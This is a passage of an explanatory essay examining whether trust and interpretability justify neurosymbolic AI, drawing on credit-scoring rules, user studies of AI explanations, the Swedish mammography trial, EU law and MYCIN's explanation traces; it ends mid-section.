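# Trust and interpretability as reasons for bringing neural and symbolic AI together

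## The two traditions of AI and the argument for joining them

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has two main traditions. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements, rules or programs, and draws conclusions from them by stated steps of inference. Neural AI, which older texts call connectionist AI, uses networks of simple numerical units and learns the strengths of the connections between units from data. For more than twenty years, some researchers have tried to combine the two, and one of their reasons is trust. They argue that where mistakes are costly, people need to understand a system before they rely on it, and that a set of rules is far easier to follow than a network.

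### One loan decision, made two ways

A real case from banking shows the difference. In 2004 Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, published a short list of rules for telling good loan applicants from bad ones. The data came from a large financial institution in the Benelux countries and covered 3,123 past applicants, with 33 inputs for each. Three of the five rules are enough to make a small symbolic program:

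- Rule A: if the loan runs for more than 12 months, the purpose is cash, savings are €12.40 or less, and the applicant has been a client for three years or less, classify the applicant as bad.
- Rule B: if the loan runs for more than 12 months, the purpose is cash, savings are €12.40 or less, and the applicant owns no property, classify the applicant as bad.
- Rule C: if savings are €12.40 or less and the applicant's economic sector is "Sector C", classify the applicant as bad.
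- In every other case, classify the applicant as good.

Suppose a homeowner who works outside Sector C asks for a 24-month cash loan. She has €10 in savings and has been a client for two years. Rule A applies, so the program rejects her application. It can print rule A as the reason. A record of the rules or steps behind one conclusion is called a trace. She can also work out that another €3 in savings or two more years with the bank would have changed the result. An auditor can read rule C before anybody has applied and ask whether the bank may lawfully treat people differently by sector. But nobody can tell from the rules alone whether they are any good. Nothing in them justifies the figure of €12.40, and only repayment records can show whether it separates good payers from bad.

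A neural network assesses the same applicant by arithmetic. It turns her 33 inputs into numbers, x₁ to x₃₃. Each unit in a middle layer multiplies each input by a connection strength w, adds the products and a learned constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ to get its value, h = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₃₃x₃₃ + b). A final unit treats the middle units' values in the same way and gives a number between 0 and 1, which the bank can read as the risk of default. Training starts from arbitrary strengths. The training program compares the network's output for a past applicant with whether that applicant defaulted, adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

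With ten middle units, such a network would have 330 connection strengths in its first layer alone. The lender could print them all, but no single number stands for "low savings" or for anything like rule A. The savings figure enters ten different sums, and its effect in each depends on the other 32 inputs. If the applicant asks what would happen if she had more in the bank, the lender can rerun the network to find out, but the answer may hold only for her. Mues and colleagues report that this lack of transparency keeps practitioners from accepting even accurate networks.

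However, an algorithm extracted their rule list from a trained neural network; nobody at the bank wrote it. The list includes only seven of the 33 inputs, so it is a simplified description of the network. How far one can treat such a description as equivalent to the network itself is a serious question.

### What counts as a combined system

Researchers call a system that uses both traditions neurosymbolic, and they disagree about how much the word should cover. The computer scientist Henry Kautz's well-known scheme of six types begins with ordinary networks whose inputs and outputs happen to be symbols, such as words. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, prefer a stricter use, in which learning by a network and reasoning in a logic are both present and fit together in a principled way. They also complain that the field has an "alphabet soup" of systems and no generally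 accepted formal definition, and they propose one:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical statement and ω is one complete way things might be. The logic function l selects the cases that satisfy the statement, the belief function b (usually a network's output) gives the weight of each case, and m is the measure that determines how the cases are added up. When every fact is either true or false, the integral is a sum. Suppose a network reads scanned loan applications and gives independent probabilities of 0.9 that savings are low and 0.2 that the applicant belongs to Sector C. Of the four possible cases, Rule C's condition holds only in the one where both are true, so the probability that the rule applies is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A person can read the rule and both probabilities, but not the calculation inside the network that turned the scan into 0.9.

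Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are a borderline case. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, holds that taking in and producing words does not make a model neurosymbolic. But once a computer executes code that the model writes, he counts the whole system as neurosymbolic, because symbols with a defined effect then help produce the result. In line with this view, a neurosymbolic system can be defined as one in which a neural network and explicit symbols with defined meanings both take part in learning or in producing the answer. This definition covers many designs, from a network that passes its output to a rule engine to a network whose training penalises it for breaking a rule.

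### The argument from trust

*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) examines how AI can avoid another "winter", a collapse of funding and confidence like the two that followed earlier booms. Four of its five authors work in radiology or cancer research. The paper lists opacity as one of the dangers. Opacity hardly matters in a game like Go, where winning is the whole aim, but it matters in health care, transport or finance, where a decision affects people's lives and nobody can explain the logic behind it.

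They then cite a survey of explainable AI for the claim that, in a fair comparison, more accurate kinds of model tend to be less interpretable. Linear regression and decision trees are easy to interpret but may be too simple to classify medical images. Yet physicians, regulators and patients will want a diagnostic system to explain its decisions before they trust it, and European data protection law increasingly requires that someone be able to retrace a decision. They write that the way forward "seems to be the convergence of symbolic and connectionist methods", which would combine the interpretability of symbolic methods with the recent success of neural ones. They see the historical division between the two as the main obstacle.

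The trade-off supports this conclusion less than it may appear to. Linear regression is a statistical method, not symbolic AI, and people can read it because it is small. So the comparison shows, at most, that simple models are easier to understand than complicated ones, and a symbolic system with many thousands of rules is not simple. Toosi and colleagues also suggest that heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that weighed most in a decision, can help users trust a network. But a heat map needs no symbolic component. If it gives users good reason to trust the network, the case for convergence is weaker, and if it doesn't, it leads people to trust a system without good reason, which a hospital should not want.

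The meaning of "convergence" also shifts in the last step of the argument. The word can refer to methods, when a network and explicit symbols work together in one system, or to research communities, when people who study networks and people who study logic come to share conferences, journals and terms. Toosi and colleagues recommend the convergence of methods, then name a social division as the obstacle to it. The two kinds of convergence may well be connected, and d'Avila Garcez argues that the split into separate conferences, journals and associations slowed progress. But methods can converge before communities do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go in 2016, combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. Four years later, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, still described openness between the two camps as very recent.

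d'Avila Garcez and Lamb start from the same worry, about "trust, safety, interpretability and accountability", and are more exact about what symbols would contribute. In a symbolic system each concept has its own identifier, which they call a localist representation. In a network a concept is typically a pattern spread over many continuous values, a distributed representation. They concede that a large base of rules may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network. Their claim concerns single cases: rules offer a trace that shows why an outcome followed, whereas a network offers only the passage of numbers from layer to layer. This is a narrower claim than that of Toosi and colleagues, and easier to defend, although it would not help the auditor who wants to know how the lending program treats everyone. The two papers also differ about who needs explanations. Patients are among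 the people whose trust Toosi and colleagues want to win by explaining. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the patient facing a diagnosis as their example of someone who may be content without an explanation.

The same motive drives current work in factories. According to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November 2026, most AI tools for manufacturing cannot explain their decisions, so plant engineers find them hard to trust or act on. A team led by the industrial engineer Soundar Kumara, with funding from the US Department of Energy, is building a system for two test cases, inspecting welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and rebalancing assembly lines at General Motors. For the welds, students are training neural networks to spot defects such as cracks and porosity (small gas holes) in images. They are also building a knowledge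 graph, a web of linked facts drawn from welding rules and standards. One link records that too fast a travel speed can cause porosity. When the network detects porosity, the system can follow that link to name the likely cause and suggest a new setting for the welder to check.

The project is still being built, so it states the hope clearly but has no results yet. It also shows the limits of the explanation. The graph explains why porosity points to travel speed, but not why the network took a grey patch in the image for porosity. If the network was wrong about the patch, the engineer gets a sensible, readable explanation of a defect that isn't there.

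This hope goes back at least to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that used about 600 rules to diagnose blood infections. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues used MYCIN to show how such a program can explain its actions. Their reason was that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can do so. Mues and colleagues likewise wanted acceptance from bankers. But a fluent explanation may persuade people to accept a bad system. To justify building AI in a particular way, the argument has to be about trust that a system deserves.

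### Five premises

With that correction, the argument comes to this:

1. Where errors are serious, people need warranted trust in the systems they use, meaning trust that exists because the system is fit for its task and that would fall if the system were worse.
2. Warranted trust requires interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs.
3. Neural networks alone are not interpretable.
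4. Symbolic systems are interpretable, but too weak alone.
5. A combination keeps the interpretability of the symbolic part and the performance of the neural part.

If all five premises hold, AI for serious uses should combine the two traditions. Recent work still relies on the last three. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe symbolic AI as brittle when information is incomplete and computationally intractable in complex settings, and neural methods as good learners that often lack explicit reasoning and interpretability. They call neurosymbolic methods promising because these "combine the interpretability of symbolic reasoning" with the ability to learn from data, which is almost word for word premise 5. They support this claim with a conceptual framework and two illustrative designs, one for semi-autonomous driving and one for ranking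 security alerts, so it is still an expectation.

The premises can fail separately. If thorough testing alone can warrant trust, premise 2 is false, and people need not be able to read a network to trust it. If researchers learn to explain trained networks well enough, premise 3 is false, and the network does not need a symbolic partner. Premise 5 looks the most vulnerable because it requires a combined system to be both accurate and explainable. Such a system might lose some of the network's accuracy to rigid rules and still, like the weld inspector, leave its most doubtful step unexplained.

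Researchers have other motives for joining the traditions, and evidence for those motives is easy to mistake for evidence for this argument. Toosi and colleagues hope that combined systems will generalise from small data sets and handle unfamiliar words. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give an example of the problem of extrapolation, in which a network that has learned the function f(x) = x from examples may go wrong on numbers far outside them, while the formula holds for any number. These may be excellent reasons to build combined systems, but they don't support premises 2 to 5, because a system that learns from a tenth of the data can be just as hard to understand as one that needs all of it. If anything, they suggest a different basis for trust. A system that generalises better makes fewer mistakes in unfamiliar cases, and d'Avila Garcez remarks that a single bad hallucination, a confident falsehood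 from a language model, is enough to destroy trust. Someone who trusts a system because it rarely fails is relying on its record, whether or not they can follow its reasoning.

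## What trust in an AI system is, and whether it needs explanations

Premise 1 of the argument is that where errors are serious, people need warranted trust in the systems they use. Premise 2 is that they can have this trust only if they understand how a system reaches its outputs. Toosi and colleagues largely take Premise 2 for granted. They call explainability "a fundamental enabler" of AI in the real world because, in their view, it ensures safe, ethical and fair use. But researchers have run many experiments on how explanations help the people who receive them, and the results are mostly discouraging. There is also a serious argument that good testing can warrant trust without any explanation.

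### Trust, reliance and warrant

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behavior. A busy operator may rely on a machine she distrusts because she has no time to do the work herself. Lee and See wanted people to rely on automation appropriately, which requires trust that matches what the automation can do. Trust is well calibrated if its overall level fits the system's ability, and it has good resolution if it rises and falls with that ability. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic program moderately on easy and hard cases alike may be well calibrated on average but not know when to overrule it.

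Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. The contract may be to predict correctly, protect private data or treat groups equally. A bank might reasonably trust its lending network to predict correctly but not to treat groups equally. On the paper's account, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, and a person trusts the system if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires risk, so an experiment that merely asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

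Trust and trustworthiness can vary independently. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program that has both a good model and an attractive interface. If the doctors trust the program because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, even though the program deserves it. They would still trust it if the model got worse. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The more trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

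Premise 1 looks sound on these definitions, at least for people who decide whether to use a system. Too much trust leads them to misuse it, and too little leads them to ignore good advice. It is less clear what the premise means for the loan applicant, who normally has no say in whether the bank uses a network and so is not relying on it in any ordinary sense. The bank's trust may be warranted even if a mistake harms her, so she may need something other than trust.

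Premise 2 is harder to defend, because Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust and only one of them involves understanding. Intrinsic trust requires that a person understand the system's true reasoning process and that this process match their existing idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree for an expert task therefore gives a layperson no intrinsic trust, however easy it is to read, because they cannot tell a sensible branch from a foolish one. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as shown by test results, a record of use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. People trust doctors in both ways, for the reasons they give and for their history of correct diagnoses.

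Explanations may still help users in a way that a test score does not, by showing when a model is likely to be right. A model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. But if an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, its answers about the first group become useful. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a model's correctness means that the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

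### When it pays to accept advice

A simple example shows how much seeing those patterns can matter. Suppose a lending system judges 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed applicants correctly, and the two groups are equally common. A loan officer working alone judges 80% of each group correctly. If she always accepts the system's advice, she is right 75% of the time, which is worse than ignoring it. If she accepts it only for salaried applicants and judges the rest herself, she is right 85% of the time, which is better than either alone.

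Most people do something in between. Let a be the share of type A cases in which she accepts the advice and b the share of type B cases, and suppose that in all other cases she decides as she would have done alone. Each acceptance on type A replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 90% chance, and each acceptance on type B replaces it with a 60% chance. Since each type makes up half the cases:

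share of correct decisions = 0.80 + 0.05a − 0.10b

| What the officer does | Accepts on type A | Accepts on type B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Accepts half the time | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Accepts more, without telling the types apart | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Partly tells the types apart | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Accepts on type A only | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Always accepts | 100% | 100% | 75% |

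If an explanation raises her acceptance rate from 50% to 80% for every type of case, she trusts the system more but makes worse lending decisions. The explanation helps only if it lets her tell the types apart.

If the officer is instead right only 60% of the time on her own, the formula becomes 0.60 + 0.15a, and accepting advice on type B doesn't lower her accuracy. Any explanation that persuades her to accept all advice instead of half will then raise her accuracy from 67.5% to 75%, although she still can't tell good advice from bad. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people have learned when to trust a system. An experiment has to count separately how often they follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

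### Experiments with a model that people can read

The most direct test of premise 2 is to give people the same model with and without showing them how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model, which Toosi and colleagues count as self-explanatory. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either the formula with its numbers or only the predicted price. For the apartments used to compare all the groups, the predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

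In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, although following them would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same difference appeared in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels. It did not appear in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before encountering the model. In a fourth, it appeared among people who received no warning,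 but not among those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who are busy with a formula do not look properly at the apartment.

The participants were laypeople doing a short online task for between $1 and $2.50, with one kind of model, and an experienced valuer might well behave differently. Still, understanding the model did not help these participants know when to doubt it, as premise 2 requires. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also make a point in favour of readable models, which is that they could design the trap because they could read the coefficients and see where the formula would go wrong. So transparency helped people who had time to study the model in advance, as an auditor would, but did not help, or even hindered, people using it case by case, as a loan officer would.

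### Experiments with explanations of single answers

Most explanations people see in practice concern one answer at a time. Early studies of these explanations seemed encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with the studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with help from the AI about 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their results, and using the AI alone would have improved them further.

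Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Across the tasks, 1,626 people took part. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the logic questions.

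On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. No kind of explanation, even one written by a human expert, significantly improved on confidence alone on any task. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

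The success of the plain confidence figure matters for premise 2. In the lending example, the figure would label each case as type A or type B, and the officer could use it without knowing how the network works. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides weak further evidence that such figures help. On a visual reasoning task, people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities were the most accurate and recovered best from its errors, although the differences between the kinds of support were not significant. A confidence figure is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their neural network's figures before using them.

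Large language models write explanations that are far more fluent than highlighted words, but in one study they did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The advice came from GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. When it came with a written explanation, people followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time against 69.9%). They rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose, but any push towards agreement was likely to raise it, because participants in the various conditions were right only 62% to 67% of the time and would have scored 75% by always agreeing.

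The same experiment also tested showing people one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, alongside the combined verdict. This also made people follow correct advice more often, but they rejected wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. The effect appeared when the two separate verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as proof that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

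In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict people's incomes, or whether students would pass a course, with advice from GPT-4o. The advice came either alone or with an explanation written to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but explanations made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

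Showing people arguments both for and against an AI's answer may help them judge when to trust it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 61% of the correct answers when they saw no explanation, and 75% when they saw an argument in favour of the answer. But the published figures imply that they also rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw that argument, about 42% compared with 47%. Showing the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, had a similar effect. Participants who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of the correct answers and rejected about 53% of the wrong ones. Both figures were higher than with no explanation,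 as they should be if trust is better placed. However, each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the gain in rejections comes to about six answers in a hundred. The result needs to be repeated in a much larger study.

A defender of premise 2 could fairly reply that in most of these experiments, people may never have seen the system's real reasoning. The written explanations were mostly texts that a language model produced to support an answer, and the highlighted words came from a separate program that approximates the network, so neither necessarily showed what produced the output. This objection does not apply to the apartment experiments, where the formula on the screen was the model. Seeing it did not help people catch errors either. But none of these experiments used a neurosymbolic system, and user studies of those are a separate and smaller body of work.

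Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is weak, since squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust associated with explainability, about 4%. The results also varied between studies much more than chance would produce. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence for or against premise 2, because most of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which can't show whether the trust was deserved. If explanations worked as they should, they would lower trust in bad systems, so the average correlation across good and bad systems might be near zero. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprint. Detailed accounts of the calculations hardly affected people's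 trust, which rested largely on the belief that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool.

### Trust from testing

If explanations do so little to help people trust AI when they should, perhaps that trust needs another basis. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on one. In his account, an expert or an expert system justifies a recommendation by showing how it rests on a causal model and on principles of the field, but medical knowledge of causes has many gaps. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody can yet explain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors had good grounds for using both drugs because the drugs worked. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of black-box AI by physicians, treats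 London's examples as the best objection to its own view. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's conclusion that careful empirical validation is the most important task, and that patients suffer when people put the demand for explanations above it.

The argument applies to symbolic systems as much as to neural ones. A program like MYCIN can display the rule behind a diagnosis, but if the rule is based on a mistaken theory of the disease, displaying it only makes the mistake more convincing, whereas a trial could reveal the mistake.

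Breast screening in Sweden is a good example of what London has in mind. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for them. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

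They then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. The medical reference service epocrates notes that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI improved detection without increasing the rate of false alarms.

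A health authority that adopts the system on this evidence has what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. If the system had been much worse, interval cancers would have risen, and the authority would have had no reason to adopt it. Nobody had to understand how the network computed a risk score. The marks on the images helped radiologists see where to look but did not explain why. Premise 2 is therefore false as a strict requirement. Mathematics provides another counterexample, because a computer can check a proof that no person has followed.

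### What a trial leaves out

Testing warrants trust only for conditions like those of the test. Jacovi and colleagues list three demanding requirements: the test cases must resemble future ones, the world must not change much in the meantime, and the measure must capture what people want from the system. Toosi and colleagues cite a review of more than 400 studies that applied machine learning to chest images of COVID-19 patients. The reviewers found none of them fit for clinical use, because of problems such as poor data, poor methods and biased designs. Better testing would address this criticism, but the review suggests that trials like the Swedish one are unusual.

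A change in conditions can also reverse a result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, a far higher share than in real screening. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, although with AI they also raised many fewer false alarms. This artificial experiment does not cast doubt on the trial, but it does mean that the trial's figures describe a system together with its radiologists and patients, and may not carry over to a clinic that sees mostly women with symptoms. A network differs from lithium in this respect, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network's behaviour may change with the scanner, the population or the next software update.

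Ordinary testing misses inputs that nobody thought to include. Toosi and colleagues mention networks that fail to recognise stop signs with graffiti on them, or that take harmless skin lesions for cancer after a subtle change to the image. Understanding might help with such cases. The apartment researchers needed only to read the formula to predict a failure on a kind of apartment that their data did not contain. Understanding can extend warranted trust or distrust beyond the conditions that anyone has tested, which is probably the strongest ground left for a weakened form of premise 2.

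The main alternative is to keep monitoring a system after its release. This works in breast screening because interval cancers eventually reveal much of what screening missed. In lending it works for only some decisions, because a bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. The bank therefore could not tell from its records that the network wrongly rejects a certain kind of homeowner. Somebody would have to examine the network's reasons, or lend to such homeowners as an experiment.

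London's critics have other replies. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports the objection that learning systems detect correlations but not causes, which makes them dangerous and could erode patients' trust in doctors. It also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that an interpretable model can in principle replace any opaque one without losing accuracy. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The experiments above give the claim about accuracy little support, though none of them tested clinicians.

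*"Just" Accuracy?* gives a different kind of reply, arguing that procedural fairness, rather than accuracy, demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients, and an accurate system ranks one of them first. The other may accept that the system is accurate and still want to know why she lost, since the ranking might rest on grounds that nobody should use. Prescribing aspirin doesn't raise this question, because the doctor isn't choosing between people. Decisions about loans and jobs are more like allocating the bed. This is a good argument for interpretability, but it doesn't support premise 2, because the hospital would owe her reasons even if everyone rightly trusted the system.

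### What European law requires

European law partly supports this idea, though less than Toosi and colleagues suggest when they write that data protection rules make black-box models harder to use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented and decisions necessary for a contract with them. In these two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

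Article 22 itself does not mention explanations, but Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form they can follow, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

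The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly harms the person's interests in health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13 does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August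 2028 for those in products covered by other EU safety laws.

None of these provisions requires an interpretable model. A bank could keep its 33-input network, rerun it with higher savings, and tell the homeowner how much more she would have needed. Under the court's reasoning, that might well be enough. The bank would have a weaker case if it decided with the network and then gave rule A as the reason, because rule A comes from a simplified description of the network and may have played no part in her case. The court's words were "actually applied", so an explanation has to describe accurately how the decision was made, whatever kind of model the bank uses.

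## When symbolic systems are interpretable and when they are not

Premise 4 claims that people can understand symbolic systems and that these systems are too weak to use alone. Each claim is true of some systems and false of others. A list of three rules and a database of millions of logical statements are both symbolic, but nobody can keep the database in their head.

### Three senses of transparency

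Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. It is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can state. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the algorithm that learned it, for instance well enough to prove that training always reaches the same solution.

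A short rule list can have all three properties. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for these people and for nobody else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- people with more than three prior offences

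A judge can apply this list from memory, and every condition is in ordinary words. CORELS, the algorithm that found the list, can prove that no other list of the same kind scores better on the training data. The defendant can also see that turning 21 changes the prediction and that one rule applies only to men.

Each of MYCIN's 600 or so diagnostic rules is easy to read, but no physician could work through them all. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model with too many rules isn't simulatable, even if each rule is simple. Lipton suggests that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. MYCIN is largely decomposable, because a condition such as "the organism is rod-shaped" has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency hardly applies, because the rules came from experts, not a learning algorithm. The procedure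 that applies the rules is simple, but the experts' reasoning behind them is not in the program.

Cyc, a much larger system, was begun in 1984 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat as an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in logic. It grew to tens of millions of statements, too many for anyone to simulate. Each statement has a defined meaning, but many hold only in a certain context (vampires exist in Dracula's world but not in ours), so a reader has to know the context as well. The logic is well understood, but Cyc relies on many specialised reasoning modules to find answers quickly, so a person can check a proof it has found but would struggle to predict which proof it will find.

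### One patient, five rules

A physician may be able to follow one of a system's conclusions even when the system is too large to understand as a whole. The five rules below are simplified from MYCIN's, except for the condition in rule 1, which is made up. The number after each conclusion is a certainty factor, which indicates how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

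1. If the organism grows both with and without air, it is facultative, meaning that it can live either way (0.8), or anaerobic, meaning that it lives without oxygen (0.2).
2. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, it is Neisseria (0.8).
3. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, it is bacteroides (0.6).
4. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
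5. If the sample came from a normally sterile site, such as blood, and the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, it may be E. coli (0.9).

Suppose a man has a fever, and bacteria grow in a sample of his blood. His physician enters that they are gram-negative rods and grow both with and without air. MYCIN works backwards from its goal of identifying the organism. Rule 2 fails because the organism isn't round. Rule 3 fails because "anaerobic" has a certainty of only 0.2, and MYCIN disregards anything that low. Rule 5 requires the organism's family. Rule 4 can supply it once the program has one more fact, so MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

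The physician can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays rule 4, with the three conditions it has already established and the one still open, and explains that the answer will help determine the family. If she types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and displays rule 5, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction. If she asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites rule 1 and the figure of 0.8. If she asks the same about the stain, it replies "You said so", as it does in a real consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce.

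Once the physician answers that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, rule 4 applies. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor, so the certainty of the family is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and that of E. coli is 0.64 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The physician can see that some of the doubt comes from rule 1. If a better test proved that the organism was facultative, the figure for E. coli would rise to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. She can also find out why MYCIN did not conclude Neisseria, because it records every rule it tried and, for each rule that failed, the condition that was not met.

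Unlike most of the explanations in the experiments on trust, this trace lists the rules that actually produced the conclusion.

### What the rules left out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, assuming that experts' rules would make sense to students, but the rules did not contain the medical reasons behind them.

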